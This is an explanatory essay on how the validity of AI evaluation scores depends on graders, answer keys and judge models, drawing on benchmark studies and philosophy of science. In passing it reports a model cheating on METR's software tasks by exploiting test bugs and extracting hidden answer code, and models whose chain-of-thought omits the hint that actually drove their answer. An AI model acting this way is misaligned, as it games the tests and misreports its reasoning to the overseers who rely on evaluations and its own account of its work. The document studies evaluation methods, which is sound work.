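# Whether AI evaluation results depend on accepted graders and labellers for their validity

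## What does a pass or fail verdict rest on?

In an AI evaluation, an evaluator gives an AI system a set of tasks, and a grader turns each output into a decision, usually pass or fail. The grader may be an answer key, a piece of software, a person or another model, and its decision on one output is called a verdict. The evaluator averages the verdicts into a score, which people use to make a claim about the system, such as that it can do school mathematics or that it refuses dangerous requests. Anyone who treats a score of 69% as evidence about the system is therefore also assuming something about the grader. The question is whether one must accept the grader before the result can count for or against the claim, and what "accept" would mean.

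### One output, from task to claim

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for language models. In its account of a benchmark, a task and a scoring rule stand in for some phenomenon, and the score then supports a claim about that phenomenon. One example is GSM8K, a collection of school word problems meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning by comparing short answers with a key.

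A benchmark might ask how many loaves a baker sells in a day if she sells 12 in the morning and half as many in the afternoon. The dataset gives 18 as the reference answer. The model writes out its working and ends with "so she sells 18 loaves". A short program extracts the last number, compares it with the reference answer, and returns a pass. If the model had ended with "18 loaves over the 2 halves of the day", the program would have extracted the 2 and failed a correct answer. Because of errors like this, Bean and colleagues ask benchmark makers to check the parsing step for accuracy and bias, separately from the reference answers.

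A pass also needs a threshold. The bakery problem involves only one comparison, but many tasks have several graders. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists three options: the combined scores must reach a set level, every grader must return a pass, or some mixture of the two. The ImageNet image-recognition contest used a more generous rule, under which a model made five guesses per picture and passed if the picture's label was among them. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) shows that this rule can give odd results. For a picture labelled "miniature schnauzer", the guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" pass, while two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign fail, although all five are plausible for a photograph of a dog in a street.

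Models vary from run to run, so evaluators often run each task several times and must also choose how to combine the results. Suppose a system passes 75% of its attempts at a task. Anthropic calculates that it will pass three attempts in a row about 42% of the time. By the same arithmetic, it will pass at least one of the three about 98% of the time. The reported score could therefore be 42%, 75% or 98% with no change in the grader or in any single verdict.

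The last element is the claim, which often has little support. Only 53.4% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed gave any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

### The judgement inside each grader

The most common grading method in that review was exact matching against an answer key, which 81.3% of the benchmarks used for at least some of their scoring, while 17.1% used language models as graders and 13.0% used human ratings. The articles date from 2018 to 2024, and the share using language models as graders has probably grown since. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes automatic grading, often by a language model, as increasingly central to the field. It is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation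 and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union.

Even an answer key, seemingly the simplest kind of grader, depends on human judgement. Anthropic's developer documentation gives the example of 1,000 tweets that people have labelled positive, negative or neutral. The model passes an item if its answer exactly matches the label. But a tweet may be ambiguous. A labeller who misses the sarcasm in "Great, another delay" will label it positive, and every model graded against that key will then fail the item if it answers "negative". Whoever chose the three categories also decided that a tweet cannot be both positive and negative.

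A pass or fail verdict from a software test rests on the judgement of the person who wrote the test. SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, gives models real problem reports from Python projects and runs each project's tests on the proposed repair. As Anthropic describes the rule, a repair passes only if it makes the failing tests succeed and breaks none of the others, so the test writers decided what counts as a repair. Anthropic's guide includes an invented task in which a model must close a security hole that lets people log in without a password. The two compulsory tests try an empty password and a missing one. The test writer has to judge whether those two cases cover the whole security hole, because running the tests cannot confirm it. Tests may also demand more than the task does. An audit of Terminal-Bench, another coding benchmark, identified the risk that a task asks for a script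 without saying where to save it, while the tests check only one location. Anthropic also reports that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking test by finding a loophole in the airline's policy, though Anthropic considers the result better for the customer.

A human rater judges each output afresh. A doctor might read a model's answers to patients and mark each one safe or unsafe. Her verdicts depend on both her medical opinion and her reading of the instructions, since "safe" could mean harmless if the patient follows the answer exactly, or harmless even if the patient only half understands it. Anthropic advises writing tasks on which two experts, working independently, would reach the same verdict.

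A trained classifier is a program that has learned to sort texts from examples. For instance, people might mark several thousand chatbot replies as harmful or harmless, and an engineer might then train a small model on them. The model returns a probability of harm for each new reply, and anything above 0.5 is a fail. These verdicts reflect the labellers' judgements only approximately, because the classifier extends them to replies that no labeller saw. They also depend on the engineer's judgement about where to set the cut-off.

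A judge model is a general language model that receives an output and a rubric of written criteria, then returns a verdict. Anthropic's sample rubric for a customer-service system includes the criterion that the system "showed empathy for customer's frustration". Somebody decided that empathy matters here, and the judge model's training determines what counts as empathy in practice. The same sample task limits the conversation to ten turns. This criterion seems more objective because a simple counter can enforce it, but somebody also had to choose the limit.

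So automated scoring still depends on human judgement, but people exercise it earlier, when they write the answer key, tests or rubric. The International Network's definition of automated evaluation allows for this, since it requires only that scoring happen "without direct human judgement of correctness for individual test items". The same guidance warns that the wish to automate can push evaluators towards measuring what a machine can score easily, at the expense of what they wanted to know.

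### How to describe a grader's errors

Suppose an evaluator has 100 outputs from one model and wants to know how good the grader is. She asks a panel of experts which outputs should pass and treats their answers as correct. These answers are the reference labels, which many authors call gold labels.

| | Deserves a pass | Deserves a fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: pass | 63 | 6 | 69 |
| Grader: fail | 7 | 24 | 31 |
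| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of deserving outputs that the grader passes, here 63 of 70, or 90%. Specificity is the share of undeserving outputs that it fails, here 24 of 30, or 80%. The grader is wrong 13 times, yet the headline score is 69%, close to the correct 70%, because the wrong passes and wrong fails happen to nearly cancel. If the same grader, with the same two rates, scores a weaker model with only 20 deserving outputs in 100, it will pass 18 of those and 16 of the other 80. The weaker model's score will then be 34% when it should be 20%.

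The grader and the panel agree 87% of the time, but some of that agreement would arise by chance. A useless grader that passed everything would still agree with this panel 70% of the time. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected if two graders each kept their own pass rate but assigned passes at random. Here that is 0.70 × 0.69 + 0.30 × 0.31 = 0.576, so kappa is (0.87 − 0.576) / (1 − 0.576), or about 0.69. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is chance level, which is what the grader that passes everything would score.

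A grader is reliable to the extent that it gives the same verdict when it grades the same output again. If the column headings were "second run: pass" and "second run: fail", the same numbers would describe a rather unreliable grader, whose two verdicts differ on 13 outputs in 100. Exact matching against a key is perfectly reliable in this sense, even where the key is wrong. Measuring reliability therefore requires no reference labels, but estimates of sensitivity and specificity are only as good as the panel's labels, and panel members disagree. In Bean and colleagues' survey of how people grade language models, two reviewers independently classified the same 46 articles, and their agreement was 0.524 on a statistic related to Cohen's kappa.

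The table does not include validity, which three American professional bodies define as the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation of test scores for a proposed use (quoted in Shepard, 2016, *Evaluating test validity*). Validity belongs to the conclusion drawn from a test, and the same test can support one conclusion but not another. *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) illustrates this with the blood test for prostate-specific antigen. The test is highly reliable and its results are closely associated with prostate cancer. But doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because the level is often high in men without cancer, the biopsies that follow are often unnecessary, and treating the cancers it finds often does not help patients. It remains useful for monitoring patients after diagnosis and treatment.

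### Measurement, assumptions, inference

Freiesleben and Zezulka, whose paper the journal *Philosophy of Science* accepted in August 2026, bring this understanding of validity to machine learning. Their model is Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), a long article on educational testing. For Kane, a network of inferences and assumptions leads from what a test taker did to what people conclude, and a conclusion that needs a doubtful step is not valid. Freiesleben and Zezulka put the core of the idea in one line:

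M(F) ∧ A → I

M(F) is the measurement, meaning the scores of a set of models F. I is the inference someone wants to draw, and A is the set of background assumptions that, together with the scores, imply I. The evaluation does not test these assumptions, but the inference does not follow from the scores without them.

Under this account, a researcher states the intended inference, lists the conditions that would make it valid, gathers evidence for and against each condition, and then narrows the inference to what the evidence supports. For example, in 2019 Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test set using the original method, and models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, though their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore keep the claim about which models are better but give up the claim that error rates on ImageNet are error rates at recognising images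 in general.

Nearly every other inference depends on generalising from the examples in the test to new examples of the same kind. Let f(x) be the model's answer to input x, y the label of that input, and ℓ the rule that counts an error when the two differ. The score on n examples is the empirical error, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), which is used to estimate the expected error, E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the average over the whole population from which the examples come. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify this generalisation: the test data are independent of the model, so that nobody trained it on them; the pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) are independent draws from a single distribution; and there are enough pairs.

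All three conditions concern sampling, and none requires the labels to be correct. If labellers consistently misread sarcasm and so mislabel 5% of tweets, the tweet-label pairs can still be independent draws from one distribution. A model that reads every tweet correctly will then score 95%, and a larger sample will only make that figure more precise. The three conditions therefore support an estimate of how often the model matches the labels. Estimating how often it is right requires a further assumption, that the labels are sound, or at least that their errors are too few or too harmless to affect the inference.

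Freiesleben and Zezulka's list of inferences has no separate step for scoring. They discuss labels further along, where they ask whether ImageNet represents the general task of recognising images, and cite an estimate that about 20% of its pictures have several plausible labels, though each carries only one. Kane's framework, as Cook and Hatala teach it, does have a scoring step, which comes before generalisation and covers whether the recorded score captures what the test taker did. The soundness of the grader belongs in that step. Each later step builds on the earlier ones, and *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (2024) concludes that the whole validity argument fails if an early assumption has no evidence behind it. Examiners already face this problem when generative AI marks written exam answers, and Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2025), at the testing company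 ETS, propose practices for collecting validity evidence in such cases.

An evaluation may not need to begin with a certified grader, because the schema is a conditional. If an assumption in A is false, the scores no longer establish I by that route, but I may still be true, and a weaker assumption may be enough to establish it. Freiesleben and Zezulka present their conditions as sufficient, not necessary, and treat validity as a matter of degree. For example, if no one can show that the answer key is entirely right, it may be enough to assume that it is right on at least 98% of items.

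There are three separate questions here. The first is whether the score depends on the grader, which an evaluator can test for a given set of outputs by regrading them with a different grader and seeing whether the score changes. The second is whether anyone must accept the grader before its verdicts count as evidence. No such experiment can settle this, because a score may depend heavily on a grader whose soundness nobody has yet considered. The answer depends largely on whether accepting the grader means believing that it is sound or only assuming so for the purpose in hand. The third is what follows if the grader is wrong, which varies with the claim. The 13 bad verdicts in the table barely affect a claim about that model's average, but they invalidate a claim about any of the 13 outputs concerned, and an evaluator can't identify those outputs from the score.

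## Does the result change when only the grader changes?

Evaluators can easily regrade a model's outputs once they have stored them. Several research groups did this in 2026, changing only the grader or the counting method. The scores often changed substantially, though some hardly changed.

A score may change because one of the graders makes mistakes, or because the graders apply different definitions and each correctly measures a different thing. Sometimes everyone agrees about what the model did, but evaluators count it differently. It matters which explanation applies because only mistakes make a grader unsound.

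### Three classifiers, one set of reasoning traces

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People who hope to supervise models by reading this reasoning need it to acknowledge whatever influenced the answer, and researchers call it faithful if it does. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, asked how much measurements of faithfulness depend on the grader. Twelve models answered 498 multiple-choice questions, once without help and again with hints that each pointed to a particular wrong answer. Young kept the 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer and ran three classifiers on the reasoning in each to judge whether it acknowledged the hint.

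The simplest classifier searches the text for 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested", and rates any trace that contains one as faithful. A two-stage pipeline runs the same search, then gives the traces without a match to three language models, which vote. The third classifier is a single model, Claude Sonnet 4, which Young used to judge whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. The pattern search rated 74.4% of the traces faithful, the pipeline 82.6% and the Sonnet judge 69.7%.

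The ranking of the models changed too. Qwen3.5-27B came first under the pipeline, with 98.9%, and seventh under the Sonnet judge, with 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third, while Seed-1.6-Flash came last under both classifiers. The two rankings still had a correlation of 0.67 (1 means identical order), but with only 12 models the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.90.

Young compared the pipeline and the Sonnet judge in more detail, and their agreement varied greatly with the type of hint:

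| Type of hint | Pipeline: faithful | Sonnet judge: faithful | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (someone such as a professor suggests the answer) | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| Consistency (the model supposedly gave this answer before) | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| Unethical (improper information) | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |
| Metadata (data attached to the question) | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| Grader (information about the grading) | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |

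These differences can reverse a finding about safety. The traces come from a companion study, *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). It takes its headline rates from the Sonnet judge and lists sycophancy hints among those that models acknowledge least. When the pipeline grades the traces, sycophancy hints have the highest acknowledgement rate of any kind.

Young concludes that the classifiers disagree because they measure different things. Suppose a model writes that the professor suggested B, and that after careful analysis it also arrives at B. The pattern search passes this trace because it mentions the hint. The Sonnet judge fails it because the text presents the analysis, not the professor's suggestion, as the reason for the answer. Young calls the first standard mention and the second dependence, and considers both defensible. Which one to use depends on the claim being made. A mention is enough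 for a supervisor who only wants to know that a professor's opinion was in the prompt. Someone who wants an honest account of why the model switched to B needs the stricter standard, since this model switched after seeing the hint but its text gives the analysis as the reason.

The sycophancy results fit this diagnosis well. The pipeline passed 883 traces that the Sonnet judge failed, and the Sonnet judge passed only two that the pipeline failed. The other results fit less well. If depending on a hint is a stricter standard than mentioning it, the Sonnet judge should almost never pass a trace that the pipeline fails. Across all five hint types, it did so 722 times, including 297 with metadata hints. In Young's example, a model writes that answer D fits "the expected format". The pipeline's pattern search finds no reference to metadata, while the Sonnet judge counts the phrase as an implicit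 one. Either the pipeline missed a real acknowledgement or the Sonnet judge found one that was not there, and both would be ordinary mistakes rather than differences in standard.

Young's data can't establish his claim that the gap between the two standards is not measurement error. The study, a single-author preprint, has no human reference labels, so it can't show how many of the 2,768 disagreements between the pipeline and the Sonnet judge are mistakes by one or the other. Young acknowledges this and suggests having humans annotate a smaller sample. His practical advice doesn't depend on how many are mistakes. He recommends that researchers report the range across classifiers and not compare faithfulness rates from papers that used different classifiers.

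### The same runs under a different counting rule

METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, found a more extreme case in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reports a model's "time horizon", which is the time a skilled person needs to do a software task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

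METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. If it discards those attempts, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. If it counts them as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours.

The spread from 11 to 270 hours comes from how METR counts the attempts in which it detected cheating. Mistakes in detecting cheating may also contribute, but the figures could differ even if every run were judged correctly. None of the counting rules is obviously right. A model that steals the answer to a ten-hour task has not shown that it can do ten hours of work, so counting the attempt as a success overstates what the run shows. Counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved the task honestly had it tried. Discarding the attempt avoids assuming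 either, but doing so left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

The choice also affects comparisons with other models. As The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* points out, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had earlier reached at least 16 hours, so GPT-5.6 Sol falls either slightly below or far above it. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are designed for lengths of 16 hours or more, so any figure in that range is unstable.

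METR does not regard any of its three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing models in software and research, and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

The scoring rule can change which agent ranks higher, even when no agent cheats. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* compares GSO and SWE-fficiency, two benchmarks that test whether coding agents can make software run faster. GSO counts the tasks on which an agent reaches a reference level, while SWE-fficiency takes a harmonic mean, which weak results pull down sharply. Suppose the reference level is a speedup of 2 times. One agent makes the first of two programs 4 times as fast and leaves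 the second unchanged, while another agent makes both 1.7 times as fast. The first agent has the higher pass rate, 50% to 0%, but the second has the higher harmonic mean, 1.7 to 1.6.

Eight submissions appear on both GSO and SWE-fficiency, and their official rankings correlate at only 0.452. When *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) applied a GSO-style pass rate to the stored SWE-fficiency results, the correlation rose to 0.762. The remaining mismatch comes from the tasks and the agents' work on them. Applying SWE-fficiency's rule to the available GSO results instead reduced the agreement between the rankings.

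### Passing the tests and being merged

Mistakes and differences of definition can also occur together. SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark described earlier, passes a repair if the project's tests succeed. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches and decided whether they would merge each one into the project's code. They did not know whether a person or a model had written a patch. Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed.

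The maintainers' merge rate was 34.9 percentage points below the test score on average. Some of that gap reflects inconsistency among maintainers. METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged months or years earlier, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided every merge rate by 0.68, which would raise a rate of 34% to 50%. After this adjustment the gap was 24.2 points, and maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

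Maintainers rejected some patches because they did not fix the reported problem or broke other code. The tests exist to catch such faults, so passing these patches was a mistake even on the benchmark's own terms. Maintainers rejected other patches that worked but had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. The tests made no mistake there, since nobody wrote them to check style, and the maintainers were applying a stricter definition of success. METR found the opposite error, tests rejecting valid patches, on only 1 of the 27 issues it checked.

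The maintainers are also an imperfect reference. They worked without their usual automatic checks, and the issues were old. METR claims that a test score of 60% does not mean that a model can resolve 60% of real issues to a maintainer's satisfaction. It does not claim that the agents are incapable of producing acceptable patches, because they had no chance to revise their work after a review, as a human contributor would.

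### Replacing the judge model

Evaluators often replace a judge model when a newer version appears. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) examines the effect of doing so, using four datasets with human labels. It compares Qwen3 judges of increasing size, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and successive releases of MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7.

Only the upgrade from the 1.7-billion-parameter to the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge made a dependable difference. It raised agreement with the labels from 46.3% to 61.7% on LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons between two answers, and by less on a sample from Chatbot Arena. On a third dataset, PandaLM, even the 32-billion-parameter judge did no better than the smallest. Neighbouring MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 percentage points, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

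Two judges with the same accuracy may return different verdicts. If each is right on 86 of 100 items, they can disagree on as many as 28. The study's significance test does not rule this out, because it compares the number of changes in each direction, and equal numbers cancel. A small change in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that any particular verdict would stay the same after the upgrade.

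Yang and colleagues also found that it can be hard to tell what has changed. In one experiment, two judges debated before giving a verdict, and accuracy rose by up to 31.7 percentage points between the first round and the last. But when the software could not interpret a judge's first reply, it recorded a vote for answer A, and it did not count how often this happened. Some of the improvement may come from replacing these default votes, so Yang and colleagues do not attribute the improvement to the debate.

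In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had older and newer versions of three judge models score the same machine-learning research proposals. Upgrading the judge replaced between 37% and 59% of the proposals in the top 30%. Running the same version twice also replaces some of them, but the upgrades replaced 12 to 35 percentage points more. One new judge, Mistral-Small 3.2, gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote comments specific to each proposal, and its lists of defects distinguished sound proposals from flawed ones, so the fault lay in how it turned comments into scores.

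The comparison with a second run of the same judge is essential because judge models can be unreliable in the sense defined earlier. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran an unchanged judge on the same pairs of answers to 500 prompts from the Arena-Hard benchmark. The overall score moved by about one point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts. An evaluator who had switched judges between the two runs, without making this comparison, might have attributed all of the changes to the new judge.

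The instructions given to a judge can matter as much as the judge. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected six models' responses to 400 harmful requests and had one judge model grade them under 12 differently worded prompts, all containing the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Some wordings evidently made the judge apply the definition more strictly, and Zhang had no human labels to show which degree of strictness was right. It is therefore difficult to call the variation either a mistake or a difference of definition, and Zhang describes the benchmark as under-specified rather than inaccurate.

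### Where the graders agreed

In the same experiment, GPT-4.1's harmful rate moved by only 2.1 percentage points across the 12 wordings, and DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under every wording. The rate for harassment requests did not change, but this was an easy case because the judge found no harmful responses there. The rate for copyright requests moved by up to 39.6 points, while no other category moved by more than 5.4. Zhang suggests that copyright responses are often open to interpretation, for instance when a model paraphrases a protected text. A grader's strictness has a large effect only when many outputs lie near the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable.

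Model rankings often stay the same when the judge changes, even if the scores change. In *MLIRBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about compilers and hardware, a second judge gave every model a higher score, by 1.21 to 6.67 points, but the top three models kept their order under all six grading arrangements. However, 111 of the second judge's 738 judgements on successfully executed cases contained results that contradicted one another. *Pander Score* (2026), which measures sycophancy (the tendency to defer to what a user believes), reports that using a judge from another model family reversed no statistically significant ordering of two models, although some differences were no longer significant. When *CyclicJudge* (2026) compared judges on the MindEval benchmark, only the weakest judge put a different model first.

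A grading change can also have a small typical effect but a large effect on one model. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks. One of its tests changed the rule for extracting an answer from a model's stored output. This affected eight of the ten models. Their scores moved by a median of 1.3 percentage points, but one moved by 79.7.

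Agreement between graders is weaker evidence when they are likely to make the same mistakes. Yang and colleagues asked the smallest Qwen3 judge to vote several times on each LLMBar item and took the majority verdict. The votes largely agreed with one another, but their errors were so similar that using five votes raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

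## Must a grader be accepted before its verdicts count as evidence?

Suppose a company claims that its chatbot gives harmful answers to at most 2% of dangerous requests. An evaluator sends the chatbot 100 such requests, and a judge model that nobody has checked marks 15 of the answers as harmful. What can the evaluator conclude about the chatbot?

Philosophers have long discussed the same problem with telescopes, medical tests and eyesight. Applying their views to this judge model is an extrapolation, because they were not writing about AI graders.

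### A fail counts against the claim and the grader together

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher who worked around 1900, argued that a hypothesis in physics predicts nothing by itself. It yields predictions only in combination with other assumptions, including assumptions about how the measuring instruments work. To apply this to the judge, suppose that one of the 100 requests asks which household cleaners give off poisonous gas when mixed. Let H be the claim that the chatbot's answer is harmless, A the assumption that the judge marks every harmless answer as harmless, and O the prediction that it will mark this one as harmless. Then:

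(H ∧ A) → O

not O

therefore, not H or not A

The judge marks the answer as harmful, so O is false. Either the answer is harmful or the judge makes mistakes, but the argument doesn't establish which. Duhem made the same point about the hypotheses behind a failed prediction in physics, writing that "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*).

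His best-known example concerns Newton's followers, who held that light consists of particles. Their theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air, but Foucault's experiment indicated the opposite. Many took this to refute the particle theory. Duhem replied that it refuted only the group of propositions behind the prediction, taken as a whole. He argued that the error might lie in some assumption about how the particles behave inside water, and that physicists could have built a particle theory that fitted the result if they had wanted to.

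No simple rule settles where the error lies. When Uranus did not move as Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune. When Mercury did not move as predicted either, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it did not exist, and the anomaly remained until Einstein replaced Newton's theory. So an evaluator who always blames the judge, or always blames the chatbot, will sometimes be wrong. Duhem thought that scientists' "good sense" would guide them, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that this helps much, given how differently the two cases turned out.

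If the judge had marked the answer as harmless, that would be no more conclusive, because the answer could be harmless and the judge sound, or the judge could be one that passes everything.

Even before anyone checks the judge, the evaluator can conclude from Duhem's argument that the company's claim is false, the judge is unsound, or both, since a sound judge would hardly ever find 15 harmful answers in 100 if the true rate were 2%. If the company chose the judge and vouches for it, the company has to give up either its claim or its endorsement of the judge, but otherwise it can keep its claim without contradiction.

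### How far the blame can be moved

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended Duhem's point from physics to all our beliefs, which he pictured as a web that touches experience only at its edges. If I see no brick houses on Elm Street, I can give up my belief that there are some. But I could also decide that I am on a different street, that I am wrong about what brick looks like, or even that I am hallucinating. Quine concluded that one can keep any statement "come what may" by changing enough of the others, and that even the laws of logic are open to revision. Ariew complains in *Duhem Thesis* that later writers often credited Duhem with formulations that suit Quine better.

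On Quine's view, the company can keep claiming that its answer about household cleaners is harmless, whatever the judge returns. It can blame the judge, the program that reads the judge's replies, or the evaluator's definition of "harmful".

Laudan, in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, objects that the argument for this freedom treats whatever is logically possible as reasonable. Being able to keep any belief does not mean the evidence supports every choice equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies on Quine's behalf that the principles we use to judge which revisions are reasonable are themselves part of the web of belief, so we cannot treat them as standing outside it. This is a serious reply in a debate about the foundations of knowledge, but it gives the company little help in a dispute over a chatbot, because both sides already share ordinary standards of evidence.

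Adolf Grünbaum made a more technical objection, which Ariew also discusses. Saving H requires a revised assumption that, together with H, implies the actual result, and logic does not guarantee that a non-trivial one exists. "The judge made a mistake" is too vague to imply that the judge would fail this particular answer. "The judge marks any answer that names a poisonous gas as harmful" does imply it, but also implies that the judge will fail a first-aid leaflet about chlorine, which the evaluator can quickly test. If the judge passes the leaflet, that assumption is false and the company needs a different one.

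Quine thought some revisions were more sensible than others. He thought that people make the smallest change that restores consistency, and prefer to give up less central beliefs. The belief that a new judge model is reliable is not central, so this policy would usually favour concluding that the judge was wrong. That seems a poor rule for safety testing, since it protects whatever the company believed before the test.

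### Stopping by decision

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), Karl Popper asked how a test can end when the statements it relies on could themselves be tested for ever. Scientists compare theories with what he called basic statements, which report that a particular observable event happened at a particular place and time, such as "the needle pointed to 4 at noon". They can test any basic statement further by deriving other statements from it, but at some point they agree to accept one and stop. Popper held that this acceptance is a decision. Experience can prompt the decision but can't prove the statement, and anyone who later finds a reason to question the statement can resume the testing.

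He compared the decision to a jury's verdict. A jury follows rules to settle a question of fact so that the court can proceed. The verdict may still be wrong, and a court can set it aside if the jury broke the rules.

In the chatbot case, the evaluators could stop at either of two basic statements. The first is that the judge returned "harmful" for answer 7. This is much like a needle reading, because anyone can confirm it from the stored records without trusting the judge. But it describes only the judge's output, so it doesn't by itself contradict the company's claim. To contradict the claim, the evaluators must accept the second statement, that answer 7 is harmful. This is harder to accept because harm can't simply be observed in a text, though people who agree on a definition of harm can often agree on whether a particular answer meets it.

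Popper's view would therefore let evaluators treat the 15 answers as harmful, and the claim as provisionally refuted, once they had agreed to accept those statements and kept the answers so that others could challenge them. But Popper did not count a theory as refuted by a few stray basic statements, and asked for an effect that others could reproduce. Running the same judge again would not serve that purpose, since a judge with a fixed flaw will repeat its mistakes. The comparison with a jury also works only if there is some procedure. An evaluator who adopts a judge because it is cheap, without looking at any answers, has made the decision without following any rules.

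The standard objection to Popper is that a decision cannot make a statement true. If acceptance is only a decision, the company and its critics can decide differently. Popper answers that either side can reopen the question by testing further, so the decision has to survive other people's tests. But until somebody tests the judge, the evaluator has only an agreement, which is as good as the reasons people had for making it.

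### Four things that "accept" can mean

Popper's scientist decides to accept a statement, but a person cannot decide to believe one in the same way. L. Jonathan Cohen, a British philosopher, built a theory on this difference in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). For Cohen, believing something means being disposed to feel that it is true, and such feelings are largely outside our control. Accepting something means adopting a policy of using it as a premise in a given context, whether or not one feels it is true. A defence lawyer may accept that her client is innocent when she prepares the case, while privately believing the client is guilty.

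An evaluator could therefore accept a judge in Cohen's sense without believing that its verdicts are all correct. She might think that it is wrong about one answer in ten but still treat its verdicts as correct when choosing which answers to send to a human reviewer. The same premise might be unsuitable for a published safety claim, where mistakes would do more harm. Accepting the judge lets her conclude, before any check, that the chatbot gave 15 harmful answers if the judge is right, but it is not evidence that the judge is right. The company could just as easily adopt the premise that the judge is always wrong about chemistry and derive a lower figure.

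"Accepted" can also mean that the assumption has support from something other than the result in question. A hundred answers that doctors and chemists had marked independently would provide that support for the judge. Or it can mean only that nobody has a reason to doubt the judge. An evaluator who has never thought about the judge may meet this last condition, even though she has no belief about its soundness and no deliberate policy.

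A person can have any one of these attitudes without the others. Someone can believe in a judge without evidence, or have excellent evidence for a judge and still refuse to use it. Belief matters least to whether a verdict is evidence. Discussing how data bear on hypotheses in *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem*, Sober (2004) writes, "What you happen to believe plays no role at all". A thermometer reading is still evidence of a fever even if the patient distrusts thermometers. The serious disagreement is over whether the evaluator needs independent support or only the absence of doubt.

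### How much support a verdict needs

Sober argues that a result can be evidence for a hypothesis even when we don't know which background assumption is true. In his example, a man called Newman has tested positive for tuberculosis with a kit from one of two companies, in Madison or in Middleton, and nobody knows which. Each company had tried its kit on 1,000 people known to have tuberculosis and 1,000 known not to have it. The Madison kit was positive for 997 of the people with tuberculosis and 2 of those without it, and the Middleton kit for 990 and 5.

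With the Madison kit, a positive result is about 500 times as probable if Newman has tuberculosis as if he doesn't, and with the Middleton kit about 200 times. The result therefore favours tuberculosis whichever kit the clinic used, but it is almost uninformative about which kit that was, because the two are nearly equally likely to give a positive result for a sick man. Sober thinks this refutes the general thesis that evidence can bear on a hypothesis and its background assumptions only as a group.

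Dethier (2018), in *On the Role of Auxiliary Assumptions in the Production of Evidence*, traces the problem to a confusion in Duhem's original argument. The assumptions needed to derive a prediction are not always needed for the result to be evidence. Predicting exactly what a grader will return requires assuming that it makes no mistakes, but its verdict may be evidence under much weaker assumptions.

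Sober's method can show how much less. Suppose the evaluator used one of two versions of the judge, a strict one or a lenient one, and forgot to record which. The figures are invented:

| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of marking a harmful answer as harmful | 95% | 60% |
| Chance of marking a harmless answer as harmful | 20% | 5% |
| Expected marks per 100 answers if 2% are harmful | 21.5 | 6.1 |
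| Expected marks per 100 answers if 18% are harmful | 33.5 | 14.9 |

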